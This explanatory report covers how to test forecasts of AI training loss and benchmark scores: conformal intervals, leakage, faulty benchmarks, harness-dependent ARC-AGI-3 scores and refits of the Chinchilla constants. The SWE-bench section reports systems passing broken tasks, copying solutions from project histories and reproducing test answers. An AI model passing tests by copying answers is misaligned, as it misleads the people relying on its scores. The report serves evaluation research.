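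Conformal prediction is a general method for building prediction intervals from past errors. Suppose a developer has 19 held-out errors and makes one more prediction. If the new case is no different from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking by size. An interval that extends by the 18th smallest old error on each side of the prediction will contain the new result at least 90% of the time, even if the formula is wrong. If that error is 0.06 in logarithms and the predicted loss is 1.96, the interval runs from $1.96 \times e^{-0.06}$ to $1.96 \times e^{0.06}$, or 1.85 to 2.08. A finite 90% interval requires at least nine past errors, so the four from the corner test wouldn't be enough.

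The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that swapping old and new cases wouldn't change the probabilities. Extrapolating to a planned run larger than all the others breaks this assumption. The run doesn't come from the same distribution as the others, and its error may be larger because it is further from the data.

Bryant and Liu try to restore some of the resemblance by collecting their errors from smaller extrapolations. They sort the runs by compute, fit the formula to the smallest 40%, and record its errors on all the larger ones. They repeat this, raising the cutoff by 5% of the runs each time, until it passes 85%. For a 90% interval, they drop the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the errors, which allows for a formula that tends to miss in one direction.

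Bryant and Liu's method is much better than using errors from a random split, and better than refitting the formula to resampled data and reporting the spread of its predictions. They point out that this spread shrinks as the data grows, even if the formula has the wrong shape. But their method still assumes that errors in predicting medium runs from small ones resemble errors in predicting very large runs from medium ones, and nobody can check this before training the large system. It also predicts many of the same runs several times, so 200 recorded errors provide less evidence than 200 independent ones would.

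### Leakage

Leakage, where information about the held-out results gets into the prediction, can happen even if the final fit uses none of those results. Fu and Zhan chose the best-fitting of three formulas using all 35 runs. For the held-out tests, they re-estimated its constants without the held-out runs, but those runs had already helped them choose the formula. The effect is probably small here, because their formula fitted far better than the others and earlier studies of similar training had used a formula of the same shape. The corner test would have been cleaner if they had chosen the formula using only the 15 small runs.

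A check of the decision a formula supports can also reuse data from the fit. Fu and Zhan used their formula to predict that, for the same compute, the largest BERT with about 22,000 pairs would reach a lower loss than the next size down with about 41,000. In the nearest runs in their grid, the larger model's loss was 0.690 and the smaller model's was 0.720. This is weak confirmation, because both runs were used to fit the formula and the larger model used 8% more compute.

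Dropping failed runs causes another kind of leakage. Suppose two of ten runs become unstable and produce useless systems. A tester who removes them can truthfully report a small average error on the other eight, but a developer who relies on that figure faces a 20% chance of paying for a useless system. A tester can reasonably restrict a claim to runs that finish normally if they set that restriction before the test and report the failure rate.

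A held-out test gradually becomes less reliable as researchers reuse it. Suppose a useless formula has a 10% chance of passing a small test by luck. If researchers try 20 such formulas, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, assuming the tries are independent. This can happen without cheating, for instance when several groups publish improvements on the same public data. After that, only new runs or runs kept private can provide a clean test.

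Writing the prediction down first, with a date that others can check, prevents most of this. Besides the six parts of the claim, the record should contain the formula or the rule for choosing it, the runs in the fit, the reasons that would justify excluding a run, the prediction with its interval, and the result that would count as failure. If the developer predicts a loss of 1.955 with a tolerance of 0.01, a result of 1.98 is a failure, even though the error is only about 1%.

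### Errors in the benchmark

A prediction can also miss because the score is wrong. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from real repairs to public software projects, and an AI system passes a problem if its code passes a set of hidden tests. The benchmark was already a corrected version. Three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 problems before OpenAI released 500 of them in 2024, and Epoch AI had described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low.

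In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, all of which its o3 system had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that required details missing from the problem description. In one case, the tests called a function by a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

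That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a curve fitted with a ceiling of 100% would predict too much progress near the top. The 59.4% isn't an estimate for all 500 problems, because OpenAI audited only those that o3 often failed. For the same reason, the audit would have missed many tests that accept wrong answers.

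The ceiling is also uncertain because AI systems may have seen test problems or their answers in training, which is called contamination. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its engineers considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned a required setting that was in the software's release notes but not in the problem. OpenAI then had another AI system question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three reproduced details of some problems or their official solutions. A rising score could therefore reflect better programming, more exposure to the answers or both.

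OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. Using AI agents with a final human check, OpenAI judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. Some of these reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones.

The reported top score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but only 531 tasks were sound, even by the lower count of faulty tasks. The top-scoring system must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Weak tests and copied solutions could each explain some of those passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some systems copied solutions from the projects' histories.

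FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors despite review by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI had rechecked a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20, but a 2026 review with help from AI systems found far more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original set. Scores rose while the ranking of systems stayed much the same, according to Epoch's announcement in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A forecast of which system would come first could therefore still hold after such a correction, even if a forecast of the score did not.

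In Tier 4, the hardest part, the correction affected 19 of the 50 problems, and 43 remain in the corrected set. Suppose a system can solve 60% of sound problems and none of the faulty ones. It would score about 37% on the original set and 60% on the corrected one without having improved. Someone who fits a trend to scores on the original set and checks it against scores on the corrected set would mistake the correction for progress. Rescoring the earlier systems on the corrected set and refitting the trend avoids this error, as does using the original set for both the fit and the test.

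Keeping some test problems private makes it easier to check for contamination. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and, when Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* appeared, had access to 28 of the 48 problems then used for testing. Epoch kept the other 20 private. Across two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems, five of them among the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. This gives no sign that access helped, though eight problems is a small sample. Each run solved six problems, but only four were solved in both, so chance can have a considerable effect on which problems a model solves even when its score doesn't change.

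### Two scores for one system

A benchmark without errors can still give the same AI system very different scores. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. To play, an AI system needs a harness, the software that passes it information and carries out its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports the model's results under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the system chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the system's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories, using features OpenAI designed for it.

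| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness changed the best score by 37 points, from 62.7% to 99.9%. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare systems from different developers and the Provider Adapter to measure what a system can do with its own developer's tools. Either is a legitimate outcome to forecast, but the forecaster has to specify which. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that widely published comparisons, including TNW's own, had set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Anyone who fitted a trend through 7.8% and 99.9% would be counting the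 change of harness as progress by the AI systems.

The Provider Adapter scores also show saturation, with every result close to the maximum. Guessing 98% every time would come within 2 points of all six scores, so a sophisticated formula could barely improve on that. Other measures from the same games still have room to vary. ARC Prize also counts how many moves a player needs, and with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used 51.7% fewer per level than the typical human who finished it.

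## Checking a scaling law for training loss

Of the four kinds of model, the power law for loss has the best record in held-out tests. However, one widely cited set of constants, published in 2022, gave plausible losses but implied training on about three times as much text per parameter as a better fit to the same runs did.

The formula adds a term for limited parameters and a term for limited text to the floor, $E$:

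$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

With the Besiroglu constants, ten times as many parameters cut the second term to 45% of its value, and ten times as much text cuts the third to 43%.

Because the formula adds its terms, it predicts that extra text lowers the loss of a small system by as much as that of a large one. It also treats all text as new, although developers sometimes train on the same text repeatedly. Bryant and Liu point out that it predicts an infinite loss for a system with no training data, whereas guessing evenly among 32,000 possible tokens gives a loss of only about 10.4. These flaws matter little for ordinary large runs on fresh text, which Hoffmann and colleagues designed the formula for.

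### Fitting the constants

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Train many systems, varying parameters and tokens separately. Hoffmann and colleagues used sizes from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. If every run had 20 tokens per parameter, $N$ and $D$ would rise together and the fit could barely tell their effects apart.
2. For each run, take the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured loss, $r$. This is close to the relative error.
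3. Turn each difference into a penalty with the Huber function, which is $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2$ when $|r|$ is at most $\delta$ and $\delta(|r| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta)$ beyond that, with $\delta = 0.001$. A 5% miss then counts 99 times as much as a 0.1% miss. Under plain squaring it would count 2,500 times as much, and a few odd runs could dominate the fit.
4. Search for the constants with the smallest total penalty. The standard optimiser, L-BFGS, starts from a guess and moves downhill until it stops improving. It can stop in a local dip, so researchers start it from a grid of guesses (4,500 in the Chinchilla procedure) and keep the best result.
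5. Estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping. Besiroglu and colleagues drew 240 runs at random from their 240, allowing repeats, refitted the formula, and did this 4,000 times. The spread of the answers gave standard errors of 0.03 for $E$ and 0.02 for each exponent.

The error of 0.03 on the floor of 1.82 comes from a bootstrap that assumes the five-constant formula is correct. Bryant and Liu fitted their own eight-constant formula to the Chinchilla runs and estimated the floor at 1.46, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.88.

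### Kaplan against Chinchilla

Kaplan et al. and Hoffmann et al. both found smooth power laws but drew very different advice from them. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) reports that Kaplan et al. estimated that the best number of parameters grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.73}$, and Hoffmann et al. as $C^{0.50}$. Given ten times the compute, a developer following Kaplan et al. would use 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the text, while one following Hoffmann et al. would use 3.2 times as much of each.

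*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) recounts how two later studies traced the disagreement to how the researchers had counted parameters and trained their models. Pearce and Song (2024) attributed much of it to Kaplan and colleagues leaving out the embedding parameters, a table with a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. In a small network with 8 layers and 512 numbers per token, the table holds about 26 million parameters and the rest of the network about 25 million. In a large network with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token, the table is under 1% of the total. Going from the small network to the large one multiplies the full count by about 1,300 but the count without embeddings by about 2,600, so leaving out embeddings makes the same series of models seem to grow much faster.

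Porian and colleagues (2024) found that three differences could account for the gap. The first was the compute used by the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary and, like the embedding table, makes up a larger share of a small model. The second was warmup, the initial period when the learning rate rises from near zero. A fixed-length warmup takes up more of a short run and worsens its result. The third was tuning the optimiser separately for each model size, since settings that suit one size can be poor for another.

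These problems need not cause scatter around the fitted line. If small runs are at a disadvantage that shrinks steadily with size, the points can still lie on a smooth curve with the wrong slope. Holding out the largest runs might not have exposed the error, because those runs would have shared the same counting rule and settings. Finding such a fault requires changing the procedure and checking whether the slope changes.

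### One set of runs, two recommendations

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training text. They trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text, compared models of different sizes at fixed compute, and fitted the formula for loss. The first two methods gave estimates that agreed, but the fitted formula implied using far more text.

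Besiroglu and colleagues, whose chart readings were accurate to about 0.01 in loss, found two faults in the published fit. First, Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% because $D$ is around $10^{11}$. Second, they had averaged the penalties over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that they met the optimiser's stopping rule too early.

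The table applies the formula with each set of constants to a small system and to Chinchilla. At fixed compute, 1% more parameters means about 1% less text. At the best ratio of text to parameters, the effects of these two changes on loss cancel, so $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$.

| | Published constants, rounded | Published constants, unrounded | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
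| Loss for 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.580 | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| Best tokens per parameter at that compute | 41 | 28 | 23 |
| Loss for 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Part due to the floor | 1.690 | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Part due to limited parameters | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Part due to limited text | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Best tokens per parameter at that compute | 93 | 59 | 18 |
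| Best number of parameters at that compute | 32 billion | 41 billion | 73 billion |

For the small system, the losses predicted by the unrounded and refitted constants agree to within 0.001. At Chinchilla's size the predicted losses still differ by less than 3%, but the unrounded constants give a best ratio of 59 tokens per parameter and the refitted ones give 18. (Besiroglu and colleagues give about 70 and 20.) The unrounded constants have a lower floor and a larger data term, and these differences nearly cancel in the predicted loss. The best ratio doesn't depend on the floor, so nothing there offsets the difference in the data term.

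A plot of the errors wouldn't have shown which fit was better. Besiroglu and colleagues say that once they undid the rounding, the two fits no longer looked strikingly different, though a statistical test still clearly favoured theirs. The published uncertainty was a better warning. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best model size, and an interval that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. It was so narrow because the optimiser had stopped early in the bootstrap too, which kept every refit near its starting point and made the answers seem to agree.

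The mistake would do less harm in training than the ratios suggest. If the refitted constants are right, a developer who chose 41 billion parameters instead of 73 billion would get a loss only 0.003 higher, equivalent to wasting about 11% of the compute. Choosing the 32 billion calculated from the rounded constants would waste about 20%. Loss changes very little near the best split, which is also why loss data determine that split so poorly. The 41-billion-parameter system also needs about 44% less computation for each token it produces, so a developer with many users might prefer it even knowing that it is slightly worse.

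The refit is also quite uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with very few tokens per parameter, and including them raises the recommended ratio to about 26 tokens per parameter. For runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP or more, their fit is consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40.

### Fits that the data can't separate

Fixing the optimiser doesn't guarantee a single answer. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard procedure to four published sets of runs, including Chinchilla's, with a grid of 3,125 starting points. They searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the procedure's own, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The most and least optimistic curves for each set differed in the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set.

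Some of that range comes from poor searching. The total penalty of the standard fits was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei measured this using branch and bound, a method that divides the possible constants into boxes and calculates the lowest penalty each box could contain. If that penalty is higher than the best fit's so far, the method discards the box. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats the process. Unlike a search from many starting points, branch and bound guarantees how close the best fit is to the true minimum.

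Better searching doesn't remove the ambiguity. On an artificial set of runs, two fits within 1% of the minimum penalty implied a 75-fold difference in compute at 300 times the fitted range. A developer who publishes one curve should therefore also publish the range of predictions from fits that are nearly as good. That range shows when a confident forecast depends on an arbitrary choice of starting points. It isn't a confidence interval, because nobody has shown how often the true curve lies within 1% of the minimum penalty.

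### Held-out tests of loss

The longest test comes from particle physics. High-energy particle collisions can produce jets, which are narrow sprays of other particles. *Predict before you train* describes systems that learn to sort simulated jets into 210 classes. The physicists fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 results, all from runs of at most $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, then trained five larger systems.

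| Parameters | Compute relative to the largest fitted run | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 5 times | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 times | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 times | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 times | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 times | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The errors average 0.26% and don't grow with distance from the fitted range. The formula estimates a loss of about 0.84 for a run at the top of that range on a billion jets. This is 6% to 10% above the five measured values, so a forecast of no change would have been far less accurate. The physicists couldn't determine the floor, which might be anywhere from 0 to about 0.2, so a fit can predict well at a hundred times the compute even when one of its constants is almost unknown.

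The test is less demanding than the 113-fold figure suggests, for two reasons. First, the five large systems each trained on 3 billion jets, only three times the maximum in the fit, and most of the predicted loss comes from the data term. Second, the corpus holds only about a billion jets, so the large systems went over it roughly 2.8 times. Their reported loss is a training loss on jets they had mostly seen before, while the small systems never saw a jet twice. Memorising probably made little difference with so few passes, but the test can't separate its effect from the formula's error.

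On the other hand, the large runs processed 32 times as many jets as the small runs before each adjustment of the parameters. The prediction held despite these larger batches, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on every detail of how the models were trained.

Results for language models are less impressive. Bryant and Liu fitted the Chinchilla formula to five published sets of runs, again holding out the runs with the most compute. The table gives the root-mean-square error on the held-out runs for the Chinchilla formula and their own.

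| Training runs | Number of results | Error of the Chinchilla formula | Error of the eight-constant formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, a large set of runs with one recipe | 400 | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Chinchilla | 245 | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Runs with about 5 to 640 tokens per parameter | 35 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Runs that repeat their text | 232 | 9.3% | 6.0% |
| Runs with a learning-rate schedule like Kaplan's | 238 | 9.8% | 6.3% |

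The Chinchilla formula cannot account for repeated text, so its 9.3% error there is expected. The Farseer result is more worrying because those runs use fresh text and a consistent recipe. The formula has an error of 0.9% when fitted to all 400 runs, but an error of 2.2% on the largest runs when they are left out of the fit.

The seven runs mentioned earlier, which used up to 5.4 times the fitted compute, also came from Farseer. Bryant and Liu's formula and one designed for the Farseer data both predicted their losses closely, with narrow conformal intervals. The Chinchilla formula predicted losses that were too high, and its interval was wider. Overestimating the loss makes a large run look less worthwhile than it is to a developer deciding whether to pay for it.

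Zhao and Ren reanalysed the 245 Chinchilla runs to test how well a scaling law chooses the split of compute between model size and data, instead of how well it predicts loss. They used small pilot runs to estimate the exponent for the best model size and got 0.67, closer to Kaplan's figure than to Chinchilla's. Their two corrections lowered it to 0.56 and 0.53. They report that this reduced regret at high compute, roughly the extra loss from not using the best split, by 57% and 76%. Loss changes so little near the best split that the regret may have been small to begin with. A developer would need the regret in units of loss or compute to know whether the correction was worth making.

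### One percent of what?

Most of the loss is a floor that more parameters or text can't remove, so a 1% error in the total loss is a much larger percentage of the removable part. With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.974, of which 1.817 is floor and 0.157 is removable. One percent of the total is 0.020, or 13% of the removable part. With the unrounded published constants, the removable part is 0.227, and a 1% error is about 8% of it. Both percentages are uncertain because the floor can't be measured directly.

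The particle-physics results have a similar problem because the loss falls so slowly, even though their floor may be close to zero. Going from the fourth system to the fifth triples the compute, but the formula predicts that the loss will fall by only 0.0066, or 0.9%. A formula with a 1% error isn't reliable enough to judge whether that improvement is worth the extra compute.

A tester can avoid the floor by scoring the predicted change in loss. The formula predicted that loss would fall by 0.0240 from the smallest of the five systems to the largest, but the measured fall was 0.0276. The predicted fall was 13% too small, even though each predicted loss was within 0.7% of the measured value.

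The developer in the invented example tolerated a miss of 0.01 on a predicted loss of 1.955, or about 0.5%. Four of the five particle-physics predictions would have met that standard. The Chinchilla formula's typical miss on the largest Farseer runs was more than four times that tolerance, over a much shorter extrapolation than the developer's hundredfold one. On this evidence, the developer should try at least one alternative formula and test each on a medium-sized run before trusting any of them to within 0.01.

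### What has to stay the same

The constants describe one way of training on one kind of data, and developers who change either should expect to fit them again.

The data distribution is the most obvious factor. For the billion-jet corpus, the language-model rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give a best size of about 50 million parameters, while the law in *Predict before you train* gives one at or below 100,000. The exact figure is unreliable because it is smaller than every system in the fit, but the gap is too large to be a fitting error. Differences between text datasets can matter too. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek in which better-quality text favoured fewer tokens per parameter.

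The constants also depend on the network's architecture, or design. The physicists used one design throughout and kept the ratio of depth to width roughly constant. They compared their largest system with a competing design trained on the same jets, but didn't claim that their law applied to that design. They recommend repeating both the fit and the forecast for each design.

A new tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, changes the token count $D$ as well as the loss per token. Measuring loss in bits per character, as in the Farseer data, corrects only the loss, so the developer would also have to measure the training text in characters.

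The learning-rate schedule is the easiest condition to break by accident. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss drops as they do. Someone who wants more data without more training runs might record the loss halfway through a long run and treat it as the result of a shorter one, but a short run with its own final decrease would have reached a lower loss. In most of their experiments, Bryant and Liu therefore branched off the main run at each stopping point, lowered the learning rate over the last fifth of the branch, and used only the branch's final loss.

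## Checking predictions of benchmark scores from small training runs

One formula fitted to small training runs predicted larger systems' scores on a science exam to within half a point on average. Another, fitted to small systems' scores on a mathematics test, predicted nearly 100% for a larger system that scored 12%. So a developer who can predict a planned system's loss to within 1% or 2% still has to check the score forecast for each benchmark.

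### Two routes from compute to score

In the two-step method of Bhagia and colleagues, a power law predicts the loss on a benchmark's correct answers and an S-curve converts it into a score. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, measure loss on general web text and use a simpler curve for the share of wrong answers:

$$\mathrm{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

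Here $\epsilon$ is the error of a system with a very high loss, and $k$ and $\gamma$ set how quickly the error falls as the loss falls. Each equal cut in loss removes more mistakes than the one before, so accuracy rises as in the lower half of an S-curve. The formula leaves out the upper half, where gains shrink, so the predicted error keeps falling until the loss reaches its floor.

The one-step method goes straight from compute to score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, use

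$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $C$ is training compute, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for one benchmark. $Q$ is the score, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. A score of 40% on a four-option test gives $Q = (0.40 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25) = 0.2$. If $\alpha$ were 0.2, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply $-\ln Q$ by 0.63, and the score would rise from 40% to 52%, 65% and 75%.

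OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains an early one-step forecast. As Krajewski and colleagues recount, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller runs and used a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's mean log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. Two models can have the same mean log pass rate but different average scores. For example, pass rates of 50% and 50% on two problems have almost the same mean logarithm as 90% and 28%, but the average pass rates are 50% and 59%. OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems could get worse with scale even though the overall trend was smooth.

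### Results on held-out runs

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 systems, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. For each collection, they fitted the two formulas to six small runs and predicted the share of wrong answers for a system with 6.9 billion parameters. Training that system took about 20 times as much compute as the six runs combined. The table gives each prediction's error as a percentage of the measured share.

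| Training text | ARC-Easy (science questions) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | HellaSwag (everyday events) | Average over 17 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

The average is far more predictable than the individual benchmark scores because each benchmark has little weight in it and misses in opposite directions cancel. If a system got 30% of HellaSwag wrong, an 80% error in predicting that rate would be a miss of 24 points, but it would move an average of 17 benchmarks by only 1.4 points. This helps a developer who wants a general measure of progress, but not one who has promised a customer a result on a particular exam.

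The 0.05% error was also partly luck. The same method had an error of 3.6% on a system with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. When Gadre and colleagues left the largest of the six runs out of the fit from loss to score, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. Forecasting the score took about 11 times as much compute as forecasting the loss, because the loss formula could be fitted without that run.

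Bhagia and colleagues tried the harder task of predicting scores on single benchmarks. They used small systems, trained with about 1% of the targets' compute, to predict the scores of two larger ones, which had 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the predictions were within 2 points for both targets. On four others, they were off by an average of 6.9 points, and these were often benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more.

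Krajewski and colleagues fitted their one-step formula to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and used it to predict scores on twelve benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 points. By benchmark, it ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science exam, to 5.6 on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. All these runs used 20 training tokens per parameter. When the researchers extended the formula to other ratios and held out both the largest runs and those with the most tokens per parameter, the average error was 1.8 points, twice the error on the runs used in the fit.

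A more flexible formula, a power law that can change slope once, predicted six of the twelve benchmarks better and the other six worse. Its average error was slightly larger, at 2.5 points. The averages don't show which formula to use for a given benchmark.

Krajewski and colleagues left every run that scored within 5 points of chance out of their fit. This is sensible because such scores are noisy, but it means their result applies only to benchmarks on which the small systems have already begun to succeed. If all the runs a developer can afford score near chance on a benchmark, there is no data to fit, and the formula can't predict when scores will start to rise. Gadre and colleagues similarly chose their 17 benchmarks from 46 by requiring that at least one system of 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 points.

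Each method has been more accurate than the other in one comparison. Krajewski and colleagues found an average error of 1.5 points for their one-step formula and 4.4 to 4.7 points for two-step versions, which they attribute to errors in predicted loss that grow when the loss is converted into scores. Bhagia and colleagues found that two-step predictions were more accurate, with one-step predictions missing by over 30 points. But they extrapolated much further, to models trained on several hundred tokens per parameter, and Krajewski and colleagues' formula has only two constants to estimate, while two-step formulas can have nine. I don't think either result settles which method is better in general. Both take little compute to fit once the small runs exist, so a developer can hold out the largest of those runs and check which method predicts it better.

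The developer in the invented example wanted to predict a science-exam score to within 3 points. On the three science exams in Krajewski and colleagues' set, predictions missed by an average of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.9 points. That is encouraging, but the developer's planned run is a hundredfold jump, about 15 times as large as the largest jump in that test.

### How often the relation holds

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined all 46 benchmarks that Gadre and colleagues had run. After a suitable transformation of the loss, scores followed a straight line on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as systems improved, rose and fell, fluctuated wildly, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

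Lourie and colleagues also showed that the trend can depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. On HellaSwag, systems trained on C4 and on RedPajama followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 systems seemed to do much better, reaching higher scores at a worse loss, even though the systems and their answers were the same. C4 is filtered English web text, so a system trained on it probably predicts code badly however well it understands everyday events, which shifts its points on the graph towards higher loss. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4, but C4 looked better when it was measured on code.

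This is tolerable if a developer never changes the training text, because the shift affects all the runs in a similar way. But developers often use small runs to choose between training texts, and then the choice of validation text could determine which training text looks best.

Whether scores follow a predictable trend also depends on the details of the test. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre and colleagues' results with another group's on ten benchmarks that both had used. On CommonsenseQA, as loss fell, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved smoothly in the other group's. Gadre and colleagues had offered fewer answer choices, but that may not be the cause, because the two groups also used different network designs and presented the questions differently. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend only in Gadre and colleagues' results, because the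 other group's systems covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal one.

The 39% measures how well one particular shape fits results from a set of mostly small systems, not how often forecasts fail. It counts a benchmark that follows an S-curve as irregular, even though Bhagia and colleagues' formula might describe it. It doesn't contradict Krajewski and colleagues, who tested twelve popular benchmarks and dropped the runs that scored near chance. Lourie and colleagues do establish that a developer can't assume a randomly chosen benchmark will scale predictably, so a good forecast on one benchmark, in one format, is little evidence that a forecast on another will be accurate.

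### Scores near chance

Suppose three successively larger systems have true accuracies of 25.0%, 25.3% and 26.0% on a four-option test of 1,000 questions. The standard error of each measured score is about 1.4 points, so the three scores could easily come out in the wrong order. Almost any S-curve that rises late enough will fit them, and these curves place the rise at very different system sizes.

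van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give a striking example. They fitted an ordinary S-curve to the two smallest systems in the Qwen2.5 family on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, where both scored close to zero. The curve predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter system, which actually scored 12%.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller systems lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the smaller systems' performance. That follows easily if "lack it" means that the smaller systems' scores are indistinguishable from guessing. But those systems may still have been improving in some way that the scores didn't measure.

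### All-or-nothing scoring

Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer has $\ell$ tokens and a system gets each one right independently with probability $p$. The chance of an exact match is then $p^{\ell} = e^{-\ell L}$, where $L = -\ln p$ is the loss per token.

In the invented example below, every tenfold increase in compute halves the loss on the answer tokens. The last column gives the expected number of correct answers on a test of 200 questions with ten-token answers.

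| Relative compute | Loss per token | Per-token accuracy | Exact match, 10 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Correct out of 200 (10 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 20% | 0.00001% | about 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 67% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 82% | 13.5% | 1.8% | 27 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 37% | 13.5% | 74 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 37% | 121 |

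Per-token accuracy rises from the start, but by less with each step. The exact-match score stays near zero while per-token accuracy more than triples, then climbs 23 points as per-token accuracy goes from 82% to 90%. Doubling the length of the answer delays the whole rise in the exact-match score until compute is ten times larger.

A developer who saw only 0, 0 and 4 correct answers would have little reason to expect 74 after another hundredfold increase. Yet for ten-token answers, $-\ln$ of the exact-match score halves at each step (16, 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5), which matches Krajewski and colleagues' formula with $\alpha = \log_{10} 2 \approx 0.30$. But the early scores are too low to measure. The smallest system would need about 9 million attempts, on average, to produce one correct answer, and the formula can't be fitted to a measured score of zero because zero has no logarithm.

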